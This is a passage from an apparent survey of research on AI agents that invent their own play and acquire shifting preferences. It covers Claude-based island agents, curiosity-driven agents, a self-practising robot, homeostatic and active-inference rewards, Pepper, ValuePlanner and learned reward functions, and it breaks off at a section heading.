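Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, studied agents that choose and carry out their own activities. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which they called Eko, read text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. It had no assigned task or score. Whenever it stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

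Thirteen copies each ran for thirty hours. Every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's working context and restored the island, but the agent kept its own notes and programs.

The paper looks for four signs of play, drawn from older theories of play in people and animals:

- The agent makes up rules or challenges that it doesn't need. One copy surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to go round it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
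- It returns to an activity in a new form. Another drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, after checking its notes for shapes it had already used.
- It uses objects in make-believe. One copy laid out twelve cubes as a clock face and stood in the position of the hour hand.
- It holds its goals lightly and pursues them for their own sake. One copy recorded 50 cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had been catching the blocks almost as soon as it released them. It cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

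Cloos and colleagues conclude that the agents play in a behavioural sense. They make no claim about what mechanism produces the behaviour or whether the agents enjoy it.

### How much the set-up contributed

Eko had no task, but it was given guidance in a file that described it as an agent that was curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. The researchers removed this file and shortened the instructions for five more agents, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence against the simplest objection, that the agents were acting out a description of a playful character.

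The five agents without the personality file still had a notes template with instructions to label untested ideas as hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute them. The test therefore doesn't show how often they would have run experiments without the template.

The hourly reset probably mattered too. The researchers introduced it because agents in early trials with longer sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. It also erased every construction, so an agent that wanted to build had to start again. The reset may therefore explain some of the "recurrence with variation", but not why an agent chose a sailboat after an anchor.

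The choice of language model had a large effect on how much the agents played. Five agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 played much less, even though they had the full instructions, including the personality file. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play. Another Claude model gave those scores without knowing which model it was rating, but it may share some of Opus's ideas about what counts as play.

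The models had also learned from human writing before they reached the island, and bowling, basketball and the constellation of Orion all came from that writing. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that they could use later. Their evidence supports that argument for the physical techniques, but it doesn't show that the inclination to make up games came from the agents' own experience.

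### What the agents learned by playing

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared it with a copy whose notes were empty. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, but only two of the newcomers did. The island's twelve cubes are enough for two such towers, but almost all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard creates more cubes.

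The language model's parameters never changed, so any lasting learning had to be in the notes. The researchers confirmed this by deleting particular entries. One agent's average fell from six towers to two when they deleted all its notes on making cubes with the rock, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly recorded that throwing blocks was a better way to stack them than placing them, and it built taller towers without that note. The researchers ran these tests on only three agents, which they selected for the purpose.

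Six agents also found that a block travels much higher if they throw it in mid-jump. The designers hadn't known about this effect, which an AI coding tool had added while writing the island's code.

These results fit the idea that play with no immediate use can be useful later. They don't show that play teaches more than other activities would, because the comparison group had no time on the island. A group that spent thirty hours practising tasks set by the researchers, or moving at random, would give a better test.

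### Chess programs and agents paid for surprise

The four signs can also be applied to older systems. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, a method called self-play, starting from the rules and random moves. Its reward came only from the result of the game.

An agent rewarded for surprise is closer to ordinary ideas of play. In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Nick Haber, Damian Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a room with movable objects. The agent's world-model learned to predict the effects of its actions, and its self-model learned to predict the world-model's errors. The agent favoured actions for which the self-model predicted a large error. It first learned about its own movement. As that became predictable, it gave more attention to the objects, and later it brought objects together. This practice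 also improved its predictions of how objects move and its ability to locate and recognise them.

| Sign of play | Island agents | AlphaZero | Agent paid for surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own rules | Yes | No, people supplied them | No |
| Returns to activities in new forms | Yes | Its games vary, but all serve the same unfinished task | Sometimes |
| Uses make-believe | Yes | No | No |
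| Holds its goals lightly | Yes | No, it always tries to win | It has no explicit goals |

AlphaZero does not count as playing, even though chess is a game. A person could take the opponent's king off the board by hand, but accepts the rules because otherwise there would be no game. AlphaZero has no such choice, because its simulated board allows only legal moves. Its objective also never changes from winning to losing elegantly, even if that would be more interesting. Cloos and colleagues' instructions for identifying play exclude repeated attempts to perfect one unresolved action, and self-play training fits that description fairly well.

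Haber's agent is harder to classify. It had no task from outside, changed activities as it learned, and gained nothing beyond surprise. On the information-gathering account, it plays. But it never makes an activity harder than it needs to be, and it would not pretend that a block is something else. An agent of this type can also get stuck watching a television showing random noise, and this behaviour would look more like a compulsion than a game.

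This comparison shows a limit of judging play by behaviour alone. A designer could reward each of the four signs, for instance by giving an agent points for doing something similar, but not identical, to what it did an hour ago. The agent might then pass even though the reward rule explained everything it did. Suits's definition also depends on why a player accepts a rule, which an observer can't always see. Eko's written comments offer some evidence about its reasons, but a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason guided its actions. The researchers partly allowed for this by counting words as play only when the agent's actions matched them.

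### A robot that practises before it has a job

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, use play to prepare a robot for later work. Their system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), controls a robot arm by writing programs. Language models propose tasks, plan the steps, write the code, check each step and diagnose failures. When a program works, the system saves its useful parts as reusable functions.

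RATs invents its practice tasks. A language model looks at the scene, the saved skills and a record of past failures, and writes a list of candidates. The system then picks the task $\tau$ with the highest product of novelty and expected difficulty:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \mathcal{N}(\tau) \times 4\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$$

The novelty term $\mathcal{N}$ is the average of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ over the task's object-skill pairs, where $N$ is the number of times the robot has tried each pair. $\bar{r}$ is the average estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. The second factor is 1 when $\bar{r}$ is one half and 0 when $\bar{r}$ is 0 or 1. Each of the following tasks involves one object and one skill.

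| Task | Earlier tries | Novelty | Estimated success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 24 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Open the drawer | 3 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Fold the towel | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The robot would practise opening the drawer. This rule combines a count bonus with a preference for intermediate difficulty, but applies them to whole tasks instead of single steps. It has a weakness when a task needs several skills. If the robot can always grasp and can never fold, its average success rate across the skills in "grasp the towel and fold it" is one half, so the task gets the highest difficulty factor even though the robot will fail. The task's novelty falls with each attempt, so the robot eventually moves on to another.

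After the play phase, the researchers switched off the task proposer, froze the collection of skills and tested the system on tasks that people had chosen. They compared it with CaP-Agent0, an existing system that also writes robot programs but has no play phase.

| Simulated test | CaP-Agent0 | RATs after play |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, average success | 23.2% | 43.8% |
| MolmoSpaces, average success | 21.0% | 38.0% |
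| MolmoSpaces, closing things | 36.0% | 73.0% |
| MolmoSpaces, opening things | 14.0% | 20.0% |

LIBERO-PRO and MolmoSpaces are sets of object-handling tasks. The best of three trained robot policies averaged 12.8% on LIBERO-PRO. These policies turn images and instructions directly into movements.

These gains are not all due to play, because RATs also uses a larger team of language models to plan and check its work during the test. In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the saved skills to another program-writing agent and changed nothing else. The skills raised success by 8.9 percentage points in RoboSuite, a simulator that the robot had not used for play, and by 8.8 points in real-world tests. Self-directed play also reportedly beat random play, which suggests that the choice of practice tasks mattered.

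### Inventing a task or picking one

Researchers use "play" for systems that leave very different decisions to the agent. MAGELLAN and CURIOUS, the two learning-progress systems, choose what to practise from a set of goals that people prepared. AlphaZero doesn't choose its task. Haber's agent chooses actions without setting any goal. Like OMNI-EPIC, RATs writes new tasks, but only because its designers built in a step that requests them. On the island, Eko set itself tasks without being asked for any.

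Inventing tasks doesn't by itself make a system more playful. A warehouse robot, for example, could write itself a list of useful chores every morning. A child who picks a board game from a shelf is playing, even though she didn't invent the game. She willingly accepts the game's obstacles, whereas a system that selects an exercise because it succeeds at it about half the time lacks that willingness.

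Invention matters more for what an agent can discover. RATs can propose combinations that nobody listed, though the simulator still limits which objects the agent encounters, and the functions it starts with limit what it can do with them.

### Whether useful practice is play

Zhang and colleagues state that they want the skills from the play phase to improve performance on later tasks. This aim can be compatible with the idea that play is for its own sake, because a designer's purpose can differ from the reason an agent chooses an activity. Young animals may play because play helped their ancestors survive, but a kitten chasing a leaf need not be thinking about hunting. The scoring rule in RATs likewise contains no information about the later tests, so it would choose the same practice if the researchers cancelled them.

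A stronger reason to doubt that RATs plays is that it never chooses a less efficient way to do a task. It writes a program to complete the task, keeps the parts that work and moves on. If it proposed putting a ball in a bin, its score would not favour standing on the rug first. Its practice is a good example of play on the information-gathering account, but by Suits's standard it is closer to a musician practising scales.

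Researchers could test this in machines with Chu and Schulz's method, which compared how children behaved when they needed an object and when they were playing, and looked for extra effort during play. The agent would be free to throw a ball from anywhere in a room. If it stands next to a bin when asked to put the ball in, but steps back to a rug to throw when left alone, it has taken on an obstacle it knows how to avoid. Cloos and colleagues have already given agents set tasks after thirty hours of free activity, but they measured how well the agents did, not how much needless effort the agents chose to make in each setting.

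## Preferences that shift with need and experience

An agent can change which activities it finds worthwhile without adopting a new goal. For example, a hungry animal stops seeking food once it is full. An animal that has lived in one place for years may favour that place over a better one. Researchers have built artificial agents that change in both ways, and they often use "preference" for both, although the mechanisms have little in common.

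### Reward as the satisfaction of a need

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what is rewarding, so an agent in a game can earn the same points for its tenth meal as for its first. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed computing the reward from the state of the body instead. In the simplest version, the body has one internal level $h$, such as its store of energy, and a *set point* $h^*$, the level at which it works best. The distance between them is the *drive*:

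$$D(h) = |h^* - h|$$

If a meal adds $k$ to the level, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r = D(h) - D(h + k)$$

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal is worth 20.

| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The formula is the same in every row, but the meal is rewarding when the agent's level is 60 and punishing when it is 95. At 95, the meal leaves the level further above the set point than it was below it before eating. An agent trained on this reward learns to eat when its level is low and to leave the same food alone when its level is high.

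This version has an obvious fault. The meal earns 20 at level 60 and also at level 20, although a starving animal should value food more. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula covers several needs at once and has two exponents:

$$D(H) = \left( \sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}, \qquad n > m > 1$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the meal is worth 1,200 at level 60 and 2,800 at level 20. Other needs also reduce its value. If the agent at level 60 is equally short of water, the same meal is worth only about 613, since it doesn't relieve the thirst. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence for both effects: rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

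They also proved that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided it discounts the future. The reason is visible when the discounted rewards are added up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering its drive later. Without discounting, the rewards over a fixed period add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The agent could then starve for a month and eat on the final day without lowering its total reward, which is why Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals need to discount.

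### Acting before the need arises

An agent with a need-based reward can learn to act before hunger or thirst begins, because its learning algorithm takes future rewards into account. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature dropped sharply. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

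In the model, the set point has not changed. The agent warms itself because it expects a chill, but that expectation is out of date. Someone who saw only the ninth day could still conclude that the animals had come to like being too warm.

A second experiment separates learning from satisfaction. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. In one group the water went into the mouth, and pecking at the yellow key rose and then died away. In the simulation, pecking rises because the animal learns what the key does and falls because its thirst is quenched. In the other group the same amount of water went straight into the stomach through a tube, and pecking at the yellow key never rose. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate how much a food or drink will help from its taste and smell, so water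 that they can't taste brings no reward. The estimate can also be too high, which would explain a fondness for saccharine, a sweetener with no calories.

These shifts in appetite all come from changes in needs, skills and beliefs, so none of them is strictly a change in preference. A permanent change in a set point would be a better candidate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of this field, describes a model of cocaine addiction in which the body's regulation itself adapts, and a proposal that treats one aspect of depression as a distortion of the drive function.

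They also explain that a moved set point is hard to recognise because an agent with a fixed set point can move away from it temporarily. During an infection, a higher temperature helps the body's defences, so an agent that minimises its total deviation over time may let its temperature rise to bring its immune signals back to normal sooner. From outside, this looks like a new preferred temperature.

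Later versions of the method use deep networks, and some take camera images as input or control continuous movements. Yoshida and colleagues report that it also works on real robots. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to feeding over long periods, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same reward in agents that, in one condition, can also sense a partner's internal state. For a language-model agent, the need can be a budget, as in OpenLife. The designer still picks the variables and set points in this approach. Other researchers have agents learn the reward function.

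### Preferences written as probabilities

Keramati and Gutkin mention that the drive can also be read as *surprise*, $-\ln p(H)$, where $p(H)$ is the probability of finding a living animal in the bodily state $H$. Extreme states are rare among living animals, so they have higher surprise than states near the set point. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* similarly describes its own model of the brain as reducing surprise through both choice and learning.

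This idea is central to *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that tries to do without reward. An active-inference agent has a preference distribution, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it picks actions that should make outcomes match that distribution. The agent strongly prefers an outcome with probability 0.9 to one with probability 0.1. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) call a goal "hard" when nearly all the probability is on one state and "soft" when it is spread over several. They note that someone has to write the distribution in advance because such agents generally can't learn what they ought to do, though they cite two exceptions.

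The distribution can still respond to need. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built a forager that lives on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile. Its food and water levels fall by one each step. Drinking puts it under water, where its oxygen runs down, and it dies if any of the three levels falls too far. In one version, the agent resets its preferences at every step based on what it believes about its body. The score for each resource is 15 minus the believed level, which runs from 0 to 10. With food at 8 and water at 3, food scores 7 and water scores 12, so the agent heads for water. If a drink brings the water level to 6, the score for water falls to 9.

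In another version, the preferences stay fixed, and the agent instead gets a clearer signal about whichever need it believes is most urgent but vaguer signals about the other two. The researchers compared how much of a 120-step episode each version survived on 11 grid layouts, with eight runs each.

| Version | Share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.56 |
| Preferences follow need | 0.67 |
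| Clearer signal for the urgent need | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The gain from preferences alone could be due to chance. On 72 further layouts, each change improved survival on average, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains.

Grimbly and colleagues point out that fitting a model to an agent's behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. An animal that hurries to water may want water more than before, or it may sense its thirst more clearly, and it can survive equally well either way. Measurements inside the agent did distinguish the two. Clearer sensing mainly reduced the agent's uncertainty about its body, while shifting preferences mainly kept its worst-off need further from the lethal limit. With shifting preferences, the agent also visited fewer bodily states, so it learned a good model of those states and a poor one of the rest.

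The rule "15 minus the level" never changes, even in the version with shifting preferences. If the forager's levels return to their earlier values, its preferences do too.

### Pepper, or preferring what happens often

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas et al., 2021) presents Pepper, a two-stage mechanism added to an active-inference agent so that the agent's preferences depend on its history.

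In the first stage, the agent learns a *world model*, a network that condenses each camera image into an internal state and predicts how states follow one another. The researchers then freeze the network. In the second stage, the agent acts for 50 episodes, and the only part of it that changes is its preference distribution. Any change in behaviour from one episode to the next must therefore come from different preferences or different surroundings.

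The agent chooses by planning. It imagines random sequences of actions up to 15 steps long, gives each a score called the *expected free energy*, and follows the one with the lowest score. For a plan $\pi$, the score adds up three quantities over the coming steps $\tau$:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau,\pi)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(s_\tau \mid \pi) - \log P(s_\tau \mid D)\right]}_{\text{mismatch with preferences}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\theta \mid s_\tau, o_\tau,\pi) - \log Q(\theta \mid s_\tau,\pi)\right]}_{\text{expected learning}} \Big)$$

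Here $s$ is an internal state, $o$ is an image, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $Q$ is the model's current beliefs or predictions. A plan scores badly if it leads to states whose images are hard to predict, or to states that the agent doesn't prefer. It scores well if the images are expected to reveal something about the parameters. The middle term draws the agent towards what it prefers, and the last term makes it curious.

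The researchers estimate the last term from the disagreement among five networks, which is large where the model is unsure. Since the weights are frozen, the agent can keep returning to such a place without becoming surer. In the second stage, it therefore seems to be curious about things it can no longer learn.

The preference distribution, $P(s \mid D)$, comes from counting. Every state starts with a count of 1, so the agent begins with no preferences. Each visit to a state adds a learning rate $\alpha$ to that state's count:

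$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \alpha \times (\text{visits to state } i)$$

The average preference for a state is then its share of the total count. For example, suppose there are three states, $\alpha = 1$, and the agent visits the states 6, 3 and 1 times in its first episode.

| State | Count before | Visits | Count after | Preference after | Mismatch if a plan leads there for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
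| A | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.87 |

Before the episode, each state had a preference of one third and a mismatch of 1.10. Now a plan that leads to A has an advantage of 1.25 over a plan that leads to C, and the plan that leads to C must provide that much more information or clarity to make up the difference. The agent will probably spend more of the next episode in A. If it spends ten steps there and none elsewhere, the counts become 17, 4 and 2, and its preference for A rises to 0.74. Some randomness slows this down, because the agent draws its preferences from a distribution around these averages. The distribution is wide at first and narrows as the counts grow.

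Pepper uses the same information as the count bonus, with the opposite effect, since each return makes a state more attractive.

In a second version of Pepper, the agent counts labels instead of states. The world model treats "reward" as another observation, such as whether the agent is on an ordinary tile or a goal tile. The agent starts with no preference among the labels and comes to prefer whichever it encounters most often.

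### A frozen lake that keeps changing

The researchers first tested Pepper in FrozenLake, a 16-by-16 grid of tiles with ice, holes and a goal. They added a sub-goal and removed all rewards. The agent could still tell the tiles apart but gained nothing from reaching any of them. They ran ten agents with different random seeds at each of five levels of volatility, in episodes of 50 steps. At 0% the map stayed the same. At 25% it changed every 40 steps, at 50% every 20, at 75% every 10, and at 100% on every step.

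The researchers measured exploration by comparing each agent's paths from different episodes. They used the Hausdorff distance, which is how far one path lies from the other at its furthest point. An agent that repeats the same path scores close to zero.

On a constant map, the agents settled into a small patch of the lake, and their counts became concentrated in a few states. The agents explored most at 50% volatility, taking long routes away from the start. New states kept appearing, so the counts spread out and no preference became strong. At 100% volatility, the agents explored less. They came to prefer two spots on the grid and went straight to whichever was closer, however the map changed.

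Sajid and colleagues compare this last result to ignoring a noisy television. Their pseudocode suggests a possible reason for it. At each step, it adds the state the model predicted to the counts, not the state the agent inferred after seeing the new map. The predictions varied less than those inferences, so a map that changed at random may have had little effect on the counts.

The comparison between the constant map and the changing ones is weaker than it looks, because every episode on the constant map began in the same place, while each episode on the changing maps began somewhere new. Paths that start in different places will lie further apart even if the agent explores no more. This doesn't affect the comparison among the four changing conditions, so the peak at 50% is better supported than the rise from 0%. An agent without learned preferences also explored more when the map changed,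 so not all of the effect comes from Pepper.

With label counting, most agents came to prefer ordinary ice at every level of volatility, because most of the lake is ordinary ice. A few preferred the sub-goal. The researchers conclude that Pepper needs a rich set of categories to produce distinct preferences.

They also shortened the agent's memory to the counts from the last five episodes. In tests with five agents, preferences formed and then faded. One agent on a constant map slowly lost its preference for one state and acquired another. These agents kept exploring at every level of volatility. Whether Pepper produces lasting preferences therefore depends on the memory length, which the designer chooses.

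### Looking at grey walls

The second test, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. Agents saw it through a 32-by-32-pixel camera image. Three agents ran for 50 episodes of 200 steps. In the changing version, the floor switched every ten steps between its original pattern and a random one.

The agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, whether they counted states or labels. When an episode started beside a wall, they stayed there and looked at it.

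Nobody had rewarded the agents for looking at walls, and a designer would be unlikely to. The researchers give three reasons for the behavior: the counts for walls grew quickly, the room offered few distinct states, and the model was good at predicting what would come next. Because a blank wall is easy to predict, a plan to look at it has low ambiguity, so an agent would have some reason to look at walls even if its counts were all equal. The experience of seeing walls then adds to this attraction. With three agents in one small room, the experiment can't show how much predictability and experience each contributed.

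### How "reward-free" Pepper is

Sajid and colleagues call Pepper reward-free in both training and testing. In the main text, they write that the world model learned from the movements of a random policy. But in the appendix, they write that the agent gathered its training data with Plan2Explore, a method that gave it an intrinsic reward wherever an ensemble of networks disagreed. This reward led the agent to unfamiliar parts of the map.

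So Pepper uses no *extrinsic* reward, which is still unusual, but it does use an intrinsic one, if the appendix is right. This matters in practice because the agent's preferences are about states in its world model, and the intrinsic reward influenced which states the model learned to represent well.

The second stage has no reward in the usual sense, since no learning algorithm uses a number to make past behaviour more likely. But the planner still minimises a score that the researchers wrote, and the counts still follow a rule that they chose. The agent's experience determines which states end up with high counts. The researchers acknowledge that without a reward function, designers lose the one clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent, as in a self-driving car.

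### Whether familiarity is a preference

By the definition used so far, Pepper's agents have preferences. Their ranking of outcomes is explicit in the counts, affects every plan, and depends on the agent's own experience. Two copies of the same agent that start in different places can end up wanting to be in different places, even though neither is hungry, misinformed or short of skills. The forager's preferences don't depend on experience in this way, since two foragers with the same believed levels always want the same thing.

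The counting rule does not depend on whether a visit was good. If a robot gets stuck in a corner for a whole episode, it adds 50 visits to that corner's count and comes to prefer the corner. A person locked in a room might also come to prefer it, but could instead come to hate it, and Pepper cannot represent that outcome. Because every visit strengthens the preference, an agent using this rule can never learn from experience that it dislikes something it knows well.

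"Habit" seems a better word than "preference" for much of this. Sajid and colleagues also use the word when they describe preferences and habits that may conflict with a person's objective goals, such as kleptomania. In active inference, a preferred outcome is by definition one that the agent expects its plans to bring about, so expecting something and wanting it are nearly the same in the theory. Outside the theory they can be very different, as when a commuter expects to be stuck in the same traffic jam every morning but doesn't want to be.

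Still, the agent's preference for grey walls is more than a habit of movement. The agent plans afresh at each step, using its model to look for a way to reach the states it prefers. On the most volatile lake, agents starting from new positions found their way to a favourite spot, whereas a learned sequence of moves would have taken them somewhere else. The agent flexibly pursues a goal it acquired through experience, even if it did so for a poor reason.

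### A household agent with fixed values

ValuePlanner takes nearly the reverse approach. It is a system for a simulated household robot by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, and its values never change. The researchers give each agent a "persona", a list of seven weights for bodily security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship of the home, and enrichment, which means making everyday activities more meaningful. They adapted the list from a theory of human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The agent has no assigned task, and tries to maximise

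$$\Delta V = \sum_{t} \mathbf{w} \cdot \Delta \mathbf{V}_t$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $\Delta \mathbf{V}_t$ is how much step $t$ advances each value.

The weights are fixed, but the gains depend on the situation. Suppose a persona gives achievement a weight of 0.9 and bodily security a weight of 0.5. The gains below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Activity | Gain | Weighted gain |
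|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Study a book | 6 in achievement | 5.4 |
| Rested | Sleep | 1 in bodily security | 0.5 |
| Exhausted | Study a book | 3 in achievement | 2.7 |
| Exhausted | Sleep | 8 in bodily security | 4.0 |

Although the agent always cares more about achievement, it studies when rested and sleeps when exhausted. In the researchers' own demonstration, an "Achiever" that began exhausted slept before turning to its projects. When they kept the situation the same and changed the persona, a "Hedonist" spent its time on leisure and a "Steward" cleaned.

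A language model does the weighing and proposes a series of subgoals, such as a clean table or a full cup. A second call to the model criticises the list, for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then looks for actions that achieve each subgoal, and reports if it finds none. The scoring gives less for each repetition so that the agent doesn't keep wiping the same table.

The researchers compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of running a language-model agent, using five personas with two starting conditions each. ValuePlanner's average value gain was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best alternative, and it used about 16 kinds of action, while the others used 7 to 11. Most of the advantage seems to come from the criticism, since the score fell to 12.4 without it. ValuePlanner was no better than the alternatives at acting in character. When another language model tried to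 infer each persona's ranking of values from the agent's behaviour, ValuePlanner's agreement score was 0.80, and the others scored 0.75 to 0.81. Describing the values to a language model was apparently enough to make it act on them.

A language model also produced the value scores. Zhang and colleagues had 13 people judge pairs of action sequences, and these judgements correlated strongly with the model's scores. In a separate study, people who saw only the behaviour could infer the persona's values better than chance. These results support the claim that the values are visible in the agent's behaviour. They don't show that the agent has values of its own, because the researchers wrote the weights into it.

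Zhang and colleagues consider signals such as hunger insufficient for an autonomous agent, partly because they see such signals as reactive. The animals that warmed themselves before an ethanol injection suggest that this criticism is too harsh, since a reward based on need can teach an agent to plan ahead. They also argue, more convincingly, that a set point for energy gives an agent no basis for choosing between achievement and pleasure.

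ValuePlanner has the flexibility that Pepper lacks, but experience doesn't change its weights. A Hedonist that cleaned the house every day for a year would still have a Hedonist's weights, while an agent with Pepper might come to prefer cleaning by the second week, whether or not cleaning benefited it. The researchers plan to let future versions learn new facts about objects, such as that a bowl can serve as a lid. This would give the agent new ways to achieve its ends but leave $\mathbf{w}$ as the researchers set it.

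## Agents that learn their own reward functions

ValuePlanner's weights and the formulas for need-based rewards stay fixed. In other systems, the agent still learns to collect reward, but an outer learning process with its own objective changes the reward function.

### Two levels of learning

Let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $r_\eta$ be a reward function with adjustable parameters $\eta$. The inner learner changes the policy to collect more reward:

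$$\text{inner:}\quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\eta(h_t)\Big]$$

The outer process changes the reward function:

$$\text{outer:}\quad \max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[F\big(\text{lifetime of an agent that learns from } r_\eta \text{ in } M\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history up to step $t$, and $M$ is an environment drawn at random from some collection. The *higher-order objective* $F$ scores a whole lifetime. The reward the agent collects doesn't count towards $F$, so a reward function does well only if agents that learn from it score highly under $F$.

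Suppose $F$ counts how often the robot gets through the door in 200 attempts. With a reward for the door alone, the robot might need 150 attempts to learn the route and then succeed 50 times. With a small extra reward for picking up the key, it might learn the route in 40 attempts and succeed 160 times. The outer process would keep the second reward function, although picking up the key does not itself count toward $F$.

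### When the best reward differs from the designer's measure

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced this framework with evolution in mind. $F$ is the agent's fitness, and the *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal relieved its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners varied between lifetimes, so every agent had to learn its own route. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with its best learning settings, and this one did best:

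| Agent's condition | Added to fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone also penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, but some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent seldom ate.

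At the outer level, which is fitness, water is only instrumental, as a means to food. But at the inner level, the agent gets a better reward for not being thirsty whether or not it goes on to eat, so it has a final preference for relief from thirst.

A second experiment produced something like play. Food was in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent practised opening empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. An agent with the best reward function based only on food did not begin to learn that opening boxes was useful until then.

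Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the extra reward compensates for the agent's limits. With enough time and a suitable learning algorithm, an agent rewarded only for food would also learn to open the boxes, but its life is too short. Bratman, Singh and colleagues likewise describe the outer problem in *Strong Mitigation* as a designer's choice of which reward to build into an agent.

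More time doesn't help with every limit. Singh and colleagues also tested a forager that could see a worm only when standing on it. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The forager planned with a model that wrongly assumed its current view told it everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

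$$r = \beta_F \times (\text{1 if it has just eaten}) + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for an action that it took one step ago and 0.9 for one that it took ten steps ago. Unlike a count bonus, this term recovers when the agent stays away.

| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
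|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what the designers measured did much worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function gave far more weight to exploration than to eating. But the researchers had supplied the exploration term, and the search only set its weight.

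### Learning the reward by gradient

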